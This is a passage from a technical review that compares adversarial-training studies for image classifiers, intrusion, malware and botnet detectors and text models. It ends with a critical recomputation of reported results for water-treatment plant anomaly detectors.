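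In all of these experiments the defender knew in advance which attacks would be used. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, kept six attacks out of training. They trained networks on photographs from 100 classes and tested them on L1 changes, elastic warping, disturbances to JPEG compression, and artificial fog, snow and texture patterns, all optimised to cause errors. Their score compares a network's accuracy under an attack with that of the best networks trained against that attack, and a score of 100 means the two are equal.

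| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score on L-infinity attacks | Average score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate L-infinity changes | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Large L-infinity changes | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2 changes | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity and L2 together | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Adversarial training generalises to some extent, even to snow, which is very different from an L2 change. But stronger L-infinity training improved the score on L-infinity attacks while worsening the score on unforeseen ones, so testing only on L-infinity attacks would have shown steady progress. Adding a second attack to the training doubled the computation and gained 0.2 points. Mixing simple random distortions into the training images, without adversarial examples, raised another network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly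 improved its accuracy on unaltered images.

Unlike JSMA, none of those six attacks limits the number of changed pixels. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) tests defences against an attacker who may change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Four networks trained against L-infinity changes kept an accuracy of only 5% to 7%, although all were competitive against the attacks they were built for. Networks trained against L1 changes kept about 17%. The best network trained on the new few-pixel attack reached 61.7% and still classified 89.8% of unaltered images correctly.

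The same experiments include two networks trained on PGD₀, an older few-pixel attack. They seemed robust to PGD₀ itself, with accuracies of 56% and 61%, but fell to 2.4% and 4.5% against the full set of few-pixel attacks, worse than most of the networks trained on the wrong kind of change. Training on the right kind of change is therefore not enough if the training attack is weak. This is probably the most worrying result in the image literature for anyone who retrains a detector on JSMA examples, because JSMA is also an old and fairly weak few-pixel attack.

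*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) raised accuracy under ten-pixel attacks from 41.6% to 52.8% on a 100-class version of the photographs, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2.7 points. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 1,440 ways of adapting existing image networks, all trained against L-infinity changes only, and tested them on L1 and L2 attacks and on ordinary problems such as blur. Convolutional networks first trained on large labelled collections often did best, although newer designs are more fashionable. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cleans up the input before classifying it. It was tuned on L-infinity changes and still reached 70.18% accuracy under L2 attacks on photographs of house numbers. That is a strong result for an unfamiliar attack, though L2 changes are much closer to L-infinity changes than JSMA's are.

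### What "unseen" means for intrusion detectors

Intrusion researchers have run fewer tests of this sort. Haroon and Ali (2022) compared JSMA and FGSM most directly, in *Adversarial Training Against Adversarial Attacks for Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. They used NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS17, a 2017 collection with 14 types of attack. They crafted adversarial examples with both methods on a small neural network, then tested them on six other classifiers, including a decision tree, a random forest and nearest neighbours, which labels a record from the most similar training records.

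Before adversarial training, the crafted examples lowered accuracy by about 25% to 30% on average. Training on examples from either JSMA or FGSM helped against that same method. When Haroon and Ali trained on one method and tested on the other, accuracy dropped again, and they single out the NSL-KDD results for training on JSMA and testing on FGSM as poor. Nearest neighbours was the most robust classifier in that test, but it had also been the least affected by FGSM before adversarial training. These results are consistent with how the methods differ, since JSMA makes a few large changes and FGSM makes many small ones.

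Their follow-up reports much better news. Haroon and Ali (2023), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training Based Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained on examples from JSMA, PGD and the momentum iterative method (MIM), and tested on FGSM. They also combined four classifiers into an ensemble. Its accuracy changed as follows:

| Data set | FGSM records, before hardening | FGSM records, after | Unaltered records, before | Unaltered records, after |
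|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 65% | 98.6% | 80% | 93% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 52% | 78% | 73% | 85% |
| CICIDS17 | 82.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

FGSM is "unseen" here only in a narrow sense, because the ensemble had trained on PGD and MIM, which are stronger, iterative versions of it. Leaving out JSMA instead would have been a much harder test. Haroon and Ali also use "unseen" loosely. They apply it to attacks on a classifier that has had no adversarial training at all, and elsewhere they equate "seen" with white-box and "unseen" with black-box. But what the attacker knows about the classifier doesn't determine whether the defender has trained on the attack method, since even a white-box attacker can use a method that is new to the defender.

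The accuracy on unaltered records is suspicious too. Adversarial training usually lowers it a little, but on NSL-KDD it rose by 13 points. Haroon and Ali say they made the crafted records from the test part of each data set. If the JSMA, PGD and MIM versions of a test record went into training with the correct label, the classifiers were trained on near-copies of the FGSM and original records used to test them. This would raise accuracy a lot on NSL-KDD, whose test set includes types of attack missing from its training set.

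The hardened ensemble also did better on FGSM records than on unaltered ones on NSL-KDD, which is odd. This is possibly because FGSM uses a record's correct label to choose the direction of its changes, and a classifier trained on similar changes may learn to infer the label from them. Naive Bayes, a very simple classifier, correctly classified 46.6% of the unaltered NSL-KDD records before hardening and 98% of the FGSM records afterwards, which is hard to explain as better intrusion detection. Neither suspicion is proven, but either would make the gains look larger than they are.

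Haroon and Ali also describe a better-designed experiment on denial-of-service records, in which Martins and colleagues (2019) trained detectors on three of four crafting methods (FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack) and tested them on the fourth. They measured AUC, which reflects how well a detector's scores rank attacks above harmless traffic. Without hardening, the adversarial examples reduced AUC by 13% on NSL-KDD and 40% on CICIDS17. After training on the other three methods, the reductions were 4% and 18%. This is the best evidence here that protection carries over between crafting methods on network data, and it suggests that varied training examples help.

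In *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Debicha and colleagues trained a neural network on PGD examples and attacked it with PGD, varying only the size of the changes, so they did not test the defence against an unseen method. Before that training, PGD cut the network's accuracy on NSL-KDD from 99.61% to 8.85%. Training on larger changes made the network more robust up to a point, but a strong enough attack still lowered its accuracy considerably. Raising the share of crafted records from 30% to 90% made no consistent difference, and accuracy on unaltered records fell slightly.

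Their test is easier than Haroon and Ali's because the attack was familiar, but harder because the attack was white-box and run after the hardening, so the attacker could look for the hardened network's own weak spots. Haroon and Ali crafted all their examples on a separate neural network trained on the original data, so their attacker could not adapt to the hardened detector. Distillation shows how misleading a test without adaptation can be. A test that aims a new crafting method at the hardened detector is still missing.

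### Proving that a detector is robust

Formal verification avoids the choice of attack altogether. Instead of searching for a harmful change, it tries to prove that none exists within a stated region. For a linear detector this takes one line of arithmetic. The four-feature alarm goes off if

$$3a + b - 2c + 0.5d - 1 > 0,$$

and the attacker's traffic scored 2.0. If the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.3, the score can fall by at most 0.3 × (3 + 1 + 2 + 0.5) = 1.95. The lowest possible score is 0.05, so the alarm goes off whatever algorithm the attacker uses. But the attacker could silence the same alarm by setting *a* to 0, a change of 0.8 to one feature. The proof is still correct, because that change lies outside the region.

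Neural networks are much harder to verify because they are nonlinear. A verifier usually has to use loose bounds, which become less useful as the network grows. Tramèr and Boneh note that certified defences guarantee much less robustness than adversarial training seems to achieve, and they expect the gap to widen for proofs that cover several kinds of changes to the input.

*Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* (2025) specifies how network traffic can vary, both naturally and through an attacker's efforts, and uses formal verification to check simple neural networks against those specifications. When a check fails, the verifier can supply a counterexample, which is an input within the specification that the network gets wrong. The researchers used these counterexamples, both malicious and harmless, as new training data. This resembles adversarial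 training, but the examples must satisfy the specification, whereas JSMA can produce a connection that is both mail and chat.

The resulting networks generalised well to other data sets and other attacks (probably other types of intrusion rather than other crafting algorithms), and could outperform more complex detectors. But the method has only worked on simple networks, and could not verify the more complex detectors.

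A proof also covers only the changes included in its specification, so the detector has no guarantee against other changes that attackers can make. Proving that the detector's answer stays the same throughout a region doesn't show that the answer is right, and a detector that misses an attack may also miss every nearby version of it.

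## Unrealistic training examples against realistic malware, botnet and text attacks

Most crafted examples are lists of numbers that no program, network flow or sentence would produce, but they are easy to make in large quantities. It would therefore be convenient for defenders if training on them also protected a detector against altered programs, traffic and text that still work.

### JSMA on Android malware

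Within a year of JSMA's publication, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) used it in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* to attack neural networks that classify Android apps as harmless or malicious. The data set, DREBIN, has 123,453 harmless apps and 5,560 malicious ones. It describes each app with 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks to use the camera. An average app has only 48 of these features.

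Several changes to the attack were meant to keep the malware working. It could only add features, because removing one might break the app, and it could add at most 20. These had to be features that an app declares in its manifest, a file listing the app's components and permissions, because an extra line there doesn't interfere with the code. In each round, the attack added the permitted feature with the largest derivative towards "harmless", and it stopped if no derivative was positive.

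The attack fooled the detector on 35% to 84% of the malware it had previously caught, depending on the network, adding 10 to 18 features on average. This success rate is lower than the 97% on handwritten digits, but the attacker could change far less of the input.

Grosse and colleagues tried to harden the networks by training each one a little longer on 20, 100 or 250 crafted examples. They then reran the attack on the retrained networks, which makes this a better test than the one in the power-grid study. When malware made up 30% of the training batches, 100 crafted examples lowered the attack's success rate from 73% to 67%, but 250 raised it to as much as 79%. When malware made up half of the batches, 250 examples lowered the rate from 69% to 68%, and 20 or 100 made almost no difference.

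(Elsewhere, the paper gives 63% instead of 73% for an unhardened network of the same design with the same share of malware. If 63% is the right baseline, even the 100 examples made things worse. The two figures may also come from separate training runs, in which case chance matters more than the retraining did.)

Grosse and colleagues conclude that retraining consistently helps, which seems too generous. But 250 examples is very few compared with the 18,000 that Papernot's group used for digits, so this is a weak test of what retraining could do. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) later compared twelve attacks and four defences. Adversarial training was the only one of those defences that didn't do worse on malware than on images.

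### Why a feature vector is not a program

Adding lines to an app's manifest keeps the app working, but a real attack must meet other conditions too. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets four, which *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* later repeated: the attacker must be able to make the changes, and the altered object must keep its function, look plausible and survive preprocessing. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers use a set of tests to check that the altered object still works.

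They say preprocessing might defeat the manifest attack, because a defender can look for permissions that an app requests but never uses. In *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) similarly require that an altered Windows program still keep its format, run and do its harm.

As with network traffic, an attacker can't directly turn a feature vector that evades the detector back into a working program. The attacker can follow the derivatives back to the pixels of an image, but only to the feature vector of a program, because extracting features from code is not differentiable.

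Side effects are a further problem. Suppose the attacker wants to change the features $x$ of a program by $\delta$, and does so by adding a call to some function. The call needs valid arguments and perhaps a library, which change other features too. If $z'$ is the altered program and $\mathcal{E}$ the feature extraction, the detector reads

$$\mathcal{E}(z') = x + \delta + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ stands for the side effects. They can help or hurt the attacker, who usually can't compute them in advance. In the four-feature alarm, raising *c* and lowering *b* brought the score to −0.4. If the server then sent longer replies and *a* rose from 0.8 to 1, the score would be 0.2 and the alarm would sound after all.

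Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a realistic attack on an object can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that real objects impose on the features. A detector that withstood every change within those limits would therefore withstand every realistic attack.

This is probably the best argument for training on unrealistic examples, but training covers only the changes an algorithm finds, and most algorithms look for small ones. A malware author has little reason to keep changes small. In the same paper, Pierazzi and colleagues moved pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. The modified apps evaded both a standard Android detector and a hardened version, and each took a few minutes to produce on average.

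### Three domains and seven data sets

In each of three domains, Dyrmishi and colleagues hardened one copy of a model on unrealistic examples and another on the same number of realistic ones, then ran a realistic attack against both.

| | Text | Botnet traffic | Windows malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | film reviews, offensive tweets, news | traffic from three botnets: Neris, Rbot and Virut | 17,584 programs, half of them malicious |
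| Model | DistilBERT, a small language model | neural network | random forest |
| Unrealistic attacks | DeepWordBug | PGD | PGD and two versions of MoEvA2 |
| Realistic attacks | TextFooler, PWWS | FENCE | AIMED |
| Hardening | fine-tuning on adversarial examples | adversarial training | adversarial retraining |

(A botnet is a group of infected machines that an attacker controls remotely.)

DeepWordBug swaps characters, so that "poorly" becomes "pKorly". TextFooler and PWWS replace words with synonyms, which should leave the meaning and grammar intact. A proofreading program caught 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's.

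For traffic and malware, they checked whether the altered features were consistent with one another. For instance, the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. None of PGD's examples passed, while all of FENCE's and AIMED's did. AIMED alters the malware file itself and runs each altered version in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to check that it still works.

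MoEvA2 is harder to classify. It searches by trial and selection instead of using derivatives, and one version obeys the consistency rules. All of that version's examples passed the check, but Dyrmishi and colleagues still count MoEvA2 as unrealistic because a vector can obey every known rule without corresponding to a working program.

The difference in running time is largest for malware, where the unrealistic PGD attack took 0.002 seconds per example and the realistic AIMED attack took 45 seconds. MoEvA2, which is also unrealistic, took 36 seconds. For text and botnets, the realistic attacks took about four to eight times as long as the unrealistic ones.

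### Partial protection for text

The language models went through the data once normally and then four times with adversarial examples. The table shows robust accuracy against the two synonym attacks:

| Data | Attack | Ordinary model | Hardened on DeepWordBug | Hardened on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
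| Tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| News | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Training on misspellings helped in every row, but always less than training on synonyms. The PWWS rows are the fairer comparison, because neither hardened model had trained on that attack. In those rows, misspellings gave 36% to 56% of the improvement that synonyms gave.

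Even this comparison favours TextFooler, since PWWS also replaces words with synonyms. Some of the gap may come from the similarity between the two attacks rather than their realism. Testing a different kind of realistic attack, such as rephrasing whole sentences, would have helped separate the two explanations.

Dyrmishi and colleagues extended the training on misspellings from 5 passes to 20, which produced about four times as many examples. Robust accuracy fluctuated but never reached that of the models hardened on TextFooler, which still misclassified more than half of the altered texts.

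### Full protection for the botnet detector

The botnet result is the opposite. Before hardening, the detectors' robust accuracy against FENCE was 0% on Neris, 84.9% on Rbot and 70.8% on Virut. After adversarial training with PGD it was 100% on all three, the same as after training with FENCE itself. PGD also did less damage to the detectors' AUC on unaltered traffic. On Virut, PGD training lowered it from 80.0% to 78.8%, while FENCE training lowered it to 71.9%. (The paper's discussion gives slightly lower robust accuracies, such as 96% and 99.7%, without explaining the difference.)

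The botnet test was easier than the other two because FENCE is itself a feature-space attack. It changes a feature and then adjusts the related features to keep the vector consistent. Its developers say the result can be turned back into traffic, but the experiment used only the vectors. Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no attack that altered botnet traffic directly. FENCE and PGD also both use the network's gradients and had the same L2 limit in training. The test therefore resembles a switch to another crafting method more than an attack by someone who has to alter real traffic.

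The paper doesn't give the false alarm rates behind these perfect scores, and AUC can't replace them. If hardening raised the detector's output for every input, the detector could flag everything without any change in AUC. The missing rates matter most for Rbot, where the ordinary detector's AUC was 63.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. On Neris its AUC was 97.5%, so the detector already worked before hardening.

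### No protection for the malware detector

For malware, the researchers generated adversarial examples from 1,500 malicious programs with each attack and retrained the random forest once:

| Examples added to the training data | Accuracy on unaltered programs | Robust accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2, obeying the rules | 90.60% | 75.75% |
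| MoEvA2, without the rules | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| AIMED | 91.20% | 95.24% |

Only training on AIMED's own examples helped. Increasing the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. Examples that obeyed the consistency rules didn't help either, which suggests that a few rules may not make feature-space examples realistic enough. MoEvA2 mostly changed features that describe how often each byte value occurs in the file, probably because the rules didn't constrain them. AIMED also changed many features that describe which functions a program imports.

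PGD can't attack a random forest, so the researchers crafted its examples on a substitute neural network. Tree models often resist such examples, and if the forest already classified them correctly, training on them would have changed it little. That may explain why PGD's examples were of little use, but it doesn't explain why MoEvA2's were no more useful, since MoEvA2 needs no derivatives and could attack the forest directly.

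The 19-point gain from hardening on AIMED probably overstates the benefit, because the hardened forest was tested only against AIMED, and testing against the same attack is the mildest kind of test. There was no second realistic malware attack to use as PWWS was used for text.

### Direction and aggressiveness

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the three outcomes by comparing where the attacks move their examples. For direction they use cosine similarity. If an unrealistic attack changes an input by $\delta_u$ and a realistic one changes it by $\delta_r$, this is

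$$\cos(\delta_u, \delta_r) = \frac{\delta_u \cdot \delta_r}{\|\delta_u\|\,\|\delta_r\|}.$$

It is 1 if both changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For distance they introduce a measure they call aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $\hat{x}$ is the altered one, and $D$ is the straight-line distance. The point $x^{nn}$ is the nearest unaltered example that the model correctly assigns to the attacker's target class. An aggressiveness of 1 means the attack moved the input by the distance to its nearest harmless neighbour. Dividing by that distance allows comparison between data sets with different scales.

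In the table of sizes, change A adds 0.6 to one of three features and change B adds 0.1 to each. Their cosine similarity is 0.58. If the nearest harmless flow is 0.5 away, A has an aggressiveness of 1.2 and B has 0.35.

The measured averages were as follows (the analysis leaves out the news data, which has more than two classes):

| Data | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack | Protection from unrealistic examples |
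|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | partial |
| Tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | partial |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | full |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | full |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | full |
| Malware | 0.39 | 0.01–0.02 | 42.26 | none |

They conclude that unrealistic examples are useful if they point in the same direction as the realistic ones, are similarly aggressive and change the same features.

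The malware results fit this well, but the botnet and text results don't. The unrealistic and realistic text attacks match almost perfectly in aggressiveness and closely in direction, yet protection was only partial. On the Neris and Virut botnets, PGD moved its examples only about a quarter as far as FENCE did, yet protection was complete. The directions also aren't strictly comparable across domains, because those for text were measured in the model's last hidden layer. Any attack that flips a two-class decision has to push towards the other class in that layer, so high similarity there is probably close to automatic.

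For text, they add that TextFooler's examples are more spread out than DeepWordBug's, so they cover more of the places where the model is weak. This is plausible, but their measure of spread adds up distances instead of averaging them, so it would also rise if TextFooler produced more successful examples.

The botnet result may have a simpler explanation. Both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, and FENCE changed only one other feature substantially. Training on either attack would presumably make the network rely less on that feature, so both attacks would lose their main way of evading it. The NSL-KDD networks had a similar weakness.

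(The figure of 42.26 also needs some care. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED and 629.34 for MoEvA2, whose average is only 0.02. If the larger number really belongs to AIMED, a few extreme files produced most of its average, and a typical file moved much less.)

### Training on changes that a program could make

AIMED takes so much computation that defenders seem to have to choose between realistic examples and ones that are quick to generate. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) found a way to avoid much of that computation. They hardened a model from a commercial antivirus product that reads sandbox reports, which list the files, settings and system functions that a program used while it ran.

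Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a software agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The agent edits a malicious program's report until the model classifies the program as harmless, using only edits that a working program could produce. It can add entries or rename a file throughout the report, but it can't delete entries or replace system functions, because the malware might depend on them. The researchers then train the model on the original and edited reports, and repeat the cycle 15 times.

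For the final test, they trained a new agent from scratch against the hardened model and gave it reports that neither the agent nor the model had seen. The table shows how often the agent succeeded with up to 1,000 or 2,000 edits. These limits are generous, since an average report has about 1,000 entries. One model separates malicious programs from harmless ones, and the other also names the malware family.

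| Training | Two classes, 1,000 edits | Two classes, 2,000 edits | Families, 1,000 edits | Families, 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Gradient-based examples | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Realistic edits | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Accuracy on unaltered reports stayed at about 99% throughout. Training on the gradient-based attack's examples achieved very little, which agrees with Dyrmishi's malware result. It also removes one of the doubts about that result, because the antivirus model has derivatives and the attack therefore needed no substitute model.

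A defender only needs a report that a working program could produce, without having to build the program as an attacker would. Editing reports is much faster than altering programs. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimate that running every altered program in the sandbox for 150 seconds would have lengthened training from 45 hours to about seven years. They checked with a handful of real programs that the edits were possible and left the malware working.

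The near-zero success rates are limited evidence of robustness, though, because the malware came from only three families and the final agent could make only the kinds of edits that the model had trained on. The paper also includes a theorem that a model resists an attack with probability $p$ exactly when the best possible agent succeeds with probability $1-p$. This is close to a definition, and it helps only if the trained agent is nearly the best possible, since a weaker agent could fail where a better one would succeed.

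Two more studies support training on real objects. *Improving Robustness of Malware Classifiers using Adversarial Strings* (2021) found that, for the same accuracy on unaltered data, classifiers trained on altered text strings were generally more robust than those trained only on altered internal representations of strings. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that adding correctly labelled adversarial programs to the training data lowered evasion on both of its data sets, although many of those programs can fool only the weaker classifiers.

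### Can impossible examples make a detector worse?

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues warn that training on unrealistic examples can make a model *more* vulnerable. They cite Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper on how common distortions affect image classifiers, a subject quite far from malware.

Their own results don't show it. Gradient-based training lowered the attack's success rate by 1.6 points with 1,000 edits and 8.4 points with 2,000, and it made almost no difference to the model that identifies malware families. In Dyrmishi's experiment, the two versions of MoEvA2 lowered the random forest's robust accuracy by 0.5 and 0.9 points. The test used about 1,069 malicious programs, so these drops represent between five and ten programs and could easily be chance. On botnets, training on impossible examples gave complete protection.

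Vulnerability increased most in Grosse's experiment, from 73% to as much as 79%. The adversarial examples there only added lines to a manifest, which an attacker can do, so impossible changes can't explain the increase. In Kang's image experiments, every adversarially trained network resisted unforeseen attacks better than the normally trained one.

On this evidence, training on unrealistic examples mostly wastes effort and seldom does much harm. The question remains open because few studies have directly compared it with training on realistic examples. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* that researchers still have not sufficiently explored how well adversarial training finds and repairs a malware classifier's weak spots without hurting its performance on ordinary programs.

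### When the attacker gets new options

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) addresses whether it matters which realistic examples a defender trains on. It compares two attacks that disguise Android malware by adding code from harmless apps. Both choose from the same fixed stock of code pieces. APG, the attack by Pierazzi's group, always adds the piece that lowers the detector's score most. The REPLICANT attack uses reinforcement learning to learn which pieces to add.

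They hardened seven detectors against each attacker in 15 rounds, then attacked the results with full knowledge of the detectors. These are the average success rates:

| Detectors hardened against | REPLICANT's success rate | APG's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

On average, training against REPLICANT gave better protection even against APG, which those detectors had never faced. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to more varied training examples. APG keeps reusing the same few pieces of code, while REPLICANT tries many combinations as it learns, and all the successful ones go into the training data. There were some exceptions, and APG still succeeded 51% of the time against one of the detectors trained against REPLICANT. Training against REPLICANT also lowered the detectors' average F1 on ordinary apps in the first month from 80.4% to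 74.8%, while training against APG lowered it to 77.3%.

A second experiment is much less encouraging. McFadden and colleagues removed half of the code pieces from the stock, hardened the detectors, and attacked them with the remaining half. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time. When they gave the missing pieces back to the attacker without retraining the detectors, REPLICANT's success rate rose to 91.3%. For detectors hardened against APG, it rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

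The new pieces of code came from harmless apps, as the old ones had, and the training examples were all realistic and varied. The detectors still learned to resist particular additions much more than additions in general, as one would expect from Mądry's formula.

Defenders can repeat adversarial training as attackers find new options. McFadden and colleagues tested a similar approach on three years of apps. When they updated the hardened detectors each month on newly labelled apps alone, REPLICANT's success rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding a round of adversarial training to each monthly update kept it at 0.6%, with almost no loss in detecting ordinary malware.

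However, the attacker in this experiment used a fixed strategy and couldn't learn from the changes to the detectors. In the main experiment, a new attacker trained against the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time, rather than 0.1%. The monthly figure would probably rise too if the attacker could keep learning.

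## The water-plant detector tested on recorded attacks

An algorithm generated all the attacks on the malware, botnet and text detectors. Attacks that people planned and carried out are a harder test. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest published claim that detectors trained on JSMA examples can pass it. The paper reports that water-treatment plant detectors trained partly on JSMA examples were 95% accurate on recorded attacks "not used during training".

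The 95% accuracy is calculated correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 88%. The best detector missed 37% of the attack data, and everything it caught could have come from a single ten-hour attack.

### A miniature water plant

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that produces about 19 litres of water a minute. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes its six stages. The plant takes in raw water, adds chemicals where needed, filters the water through fine membranes, destroys leftover chlorine with ultraviolet light, removes dissolved impurities by reverse osmosis and stores the result.

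Each stage has its own controller, a small industrial computer that reads the stage's sensors and switches its pumps and valves. There are 25 sensors and 26 actuators, the pumps, valves and similar devices that act on the water. Each device's name indicates its type and stage. For example, LIT-301 measures the water level in a stage 3 tank, FIT-401 measures a flow in stage 4, and P-302 is a pump in stage 3.

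In December 2015, the researchers ran the plant around the clock for 11 days and recorded all 51 values every second. They ran it normally for the first seven days and attacked it during the other four by intercepting messages on its network and changing the values in them. In one attack, they made LIT-301 report a high water level for seven minutes. The controller kept a pump running to empty the tank, although the real level was already too low. Given enough time, this could have damaged the pumps.

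The attacks disturbed a real plant, but researchers staged them and designed them to cause physical effects rather than to evade a learned detector.

The web page *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* from iTrust, the centre that distributes the data, gives the number of attacks as 41. Five had no physical effect, which leaves the usual count of 36. Kim, Yun and Kim (2019), in *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks*, found that three more were probably impossible to detect. One opened a valve that the data set doesn't cover, one failed because a tank was already full, and mechanical interlocks stopped the third from starting the pumps.

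### Training and test data

Mustafa and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They took the file that covers the attack days. It has 449,919 rows, and 53,900 of them fall within an attack.
2. They ran JSMA on data from this file and obtained 112,480 crafted examples. As in the power-grid study, a neural network supplied the derivatives.
3. They added 410,400 rows of normal operation, which made a training set of 522,880 rows.
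4. They trained three classifiers on it: a single decision tree (CART), a random forest, and gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
5. They tested the classifiers on all 449,919 rows of the attack file.

They also claim to have shown that adversarial examples greatly lower a detector's detection rate, but they report no test of this, only results for unaltered rows.

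### The results, recomputed

The paper gives a worst, an average and a best result for each classifier, with confusion matrices. These are the usual measures for detecting attacks, calculated from those matrices:

| Detector | Attack rows flagged | Detection rate | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that never raises an alarm | 0 | 0% | 0 | 88.0% | 0 |
| Random forest, all results | 0 | 0% | 0 | 88.0% | 0 |
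| CART, worst | 46 | 0.1% | 84 | 88.0% | under 0.01 |
| CART, best | 31,973 | 59.3% | 65 | 95.1% | 0.74 |
| Gradient boosting, worst | 33,664 | 62.5% | 0 | 95.5% | 0.77 |
| Gradient boosting, best | 34,060 | 63.2% | 0 | 95.6% | 0.77 |

The random forest never raised an alarm. At its worst, CART was slightly less accurate than the random forest, because its false alarms outnumbered the attack rows it caught. Gradient boosting did much better and raised no false alarms on nearly 400,000 normal rows.

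The published precision and recall are easy to misread because Mustafa and colleagues calculated them for the normal class. The random forest's recall of 1.0 means that it classified every normal row as normal, not that it caught every attack. The "false positive rate" of 0.37 for gradient boosting is the share of attack rows it missed, and its false alarm rate, the share of normal rows it flagged as attacks, is zero.

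CART's average results are inconsistent. The matrix labelled "average" is identical to the worst one, with 46 attack rows flagged, but the stated average rates imply that CART flagged about 20% of all attack rows. This may be a copying error. Or there may have been three runs, two of which produced the same poor tree, with the matrix showing the middle run and the rates being means. Two runs at 0.1% and one at 59.3% average about 20%, and the gradient boosting figures also fit this explanation.

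### One attack lasted ten hours

CART's result could jump from 46 rows to 31,973 because the attacks vary widely in length. Most lasted only minutes, but in attack 28 the researchers shut off P-302, the pump that sends water through the filters towards stage 4, for nearly ten hours. Goh and colleagues write that attacks lasted up to an hour, so they seem to have overlooked this one. Shalyga, Filonov and Lavrentyev (2018), in *Anomaly Detection for Water Treatment System based on Neural Network*, calculate that attack 28 accounts for 65% of all attack time. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, give its length as 598 minutes, or about 35,900 rows.

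That leaves about 18,000 rows for all the other attacks. Gradient boosting flagged 34,060 rows at its best, so at least 16,000 of them must belong to attack 28, and possibly all of them do. A detector that flagged all of attack 28 and nothing else would be 96.0% accurate, which is higher than the published result.

Mustafa and colleagues don't report results for individual attacks, so the claim that gradient boosting caught little else is only a hypothesis. It is plausible for two reasons.

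*Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues, 2017) tested two other detectors on the same data. Each flagged 93.6% of attack 28, or about 33,600 rows, which is close to gradient boosting's total of 33,664 to 34,060. The paper's neural network flagged 68% of all attack rows but completely missed 23 of the 36 attacks. About nine tenths of the attack rows it flagged came from attack 28.

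The other is CART's jump. Its best run flagged almost 32,000 more rows than its worst, which is more than all the short attacks contain together. A tree could detect most of attack 28 with one well-placed threshold, for instance on a flow that stops when the pump does, and small random differences in training could decide whether it finds that threshold.

(In Shalyga's results, the detection rate for this attack is only 0.03, which seems to contradict the idea that it is easy to catch. But that detector flagged 70% of attack rows overall, which would be impossible if it had missed nearly all of attack 28. It took 1,164 seconds to raise an alarm, and 1,164 divided by 35,900 is 0.03, so the figure is probably the delay as a share of the attack's length.)

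Garg and colleagues shortened attack 28 to 550 seconds in their own experiments because its length would have biased every score. With that change, a detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 95.5% on this file, about the same as the headline result.

### How unseen were the attacks?

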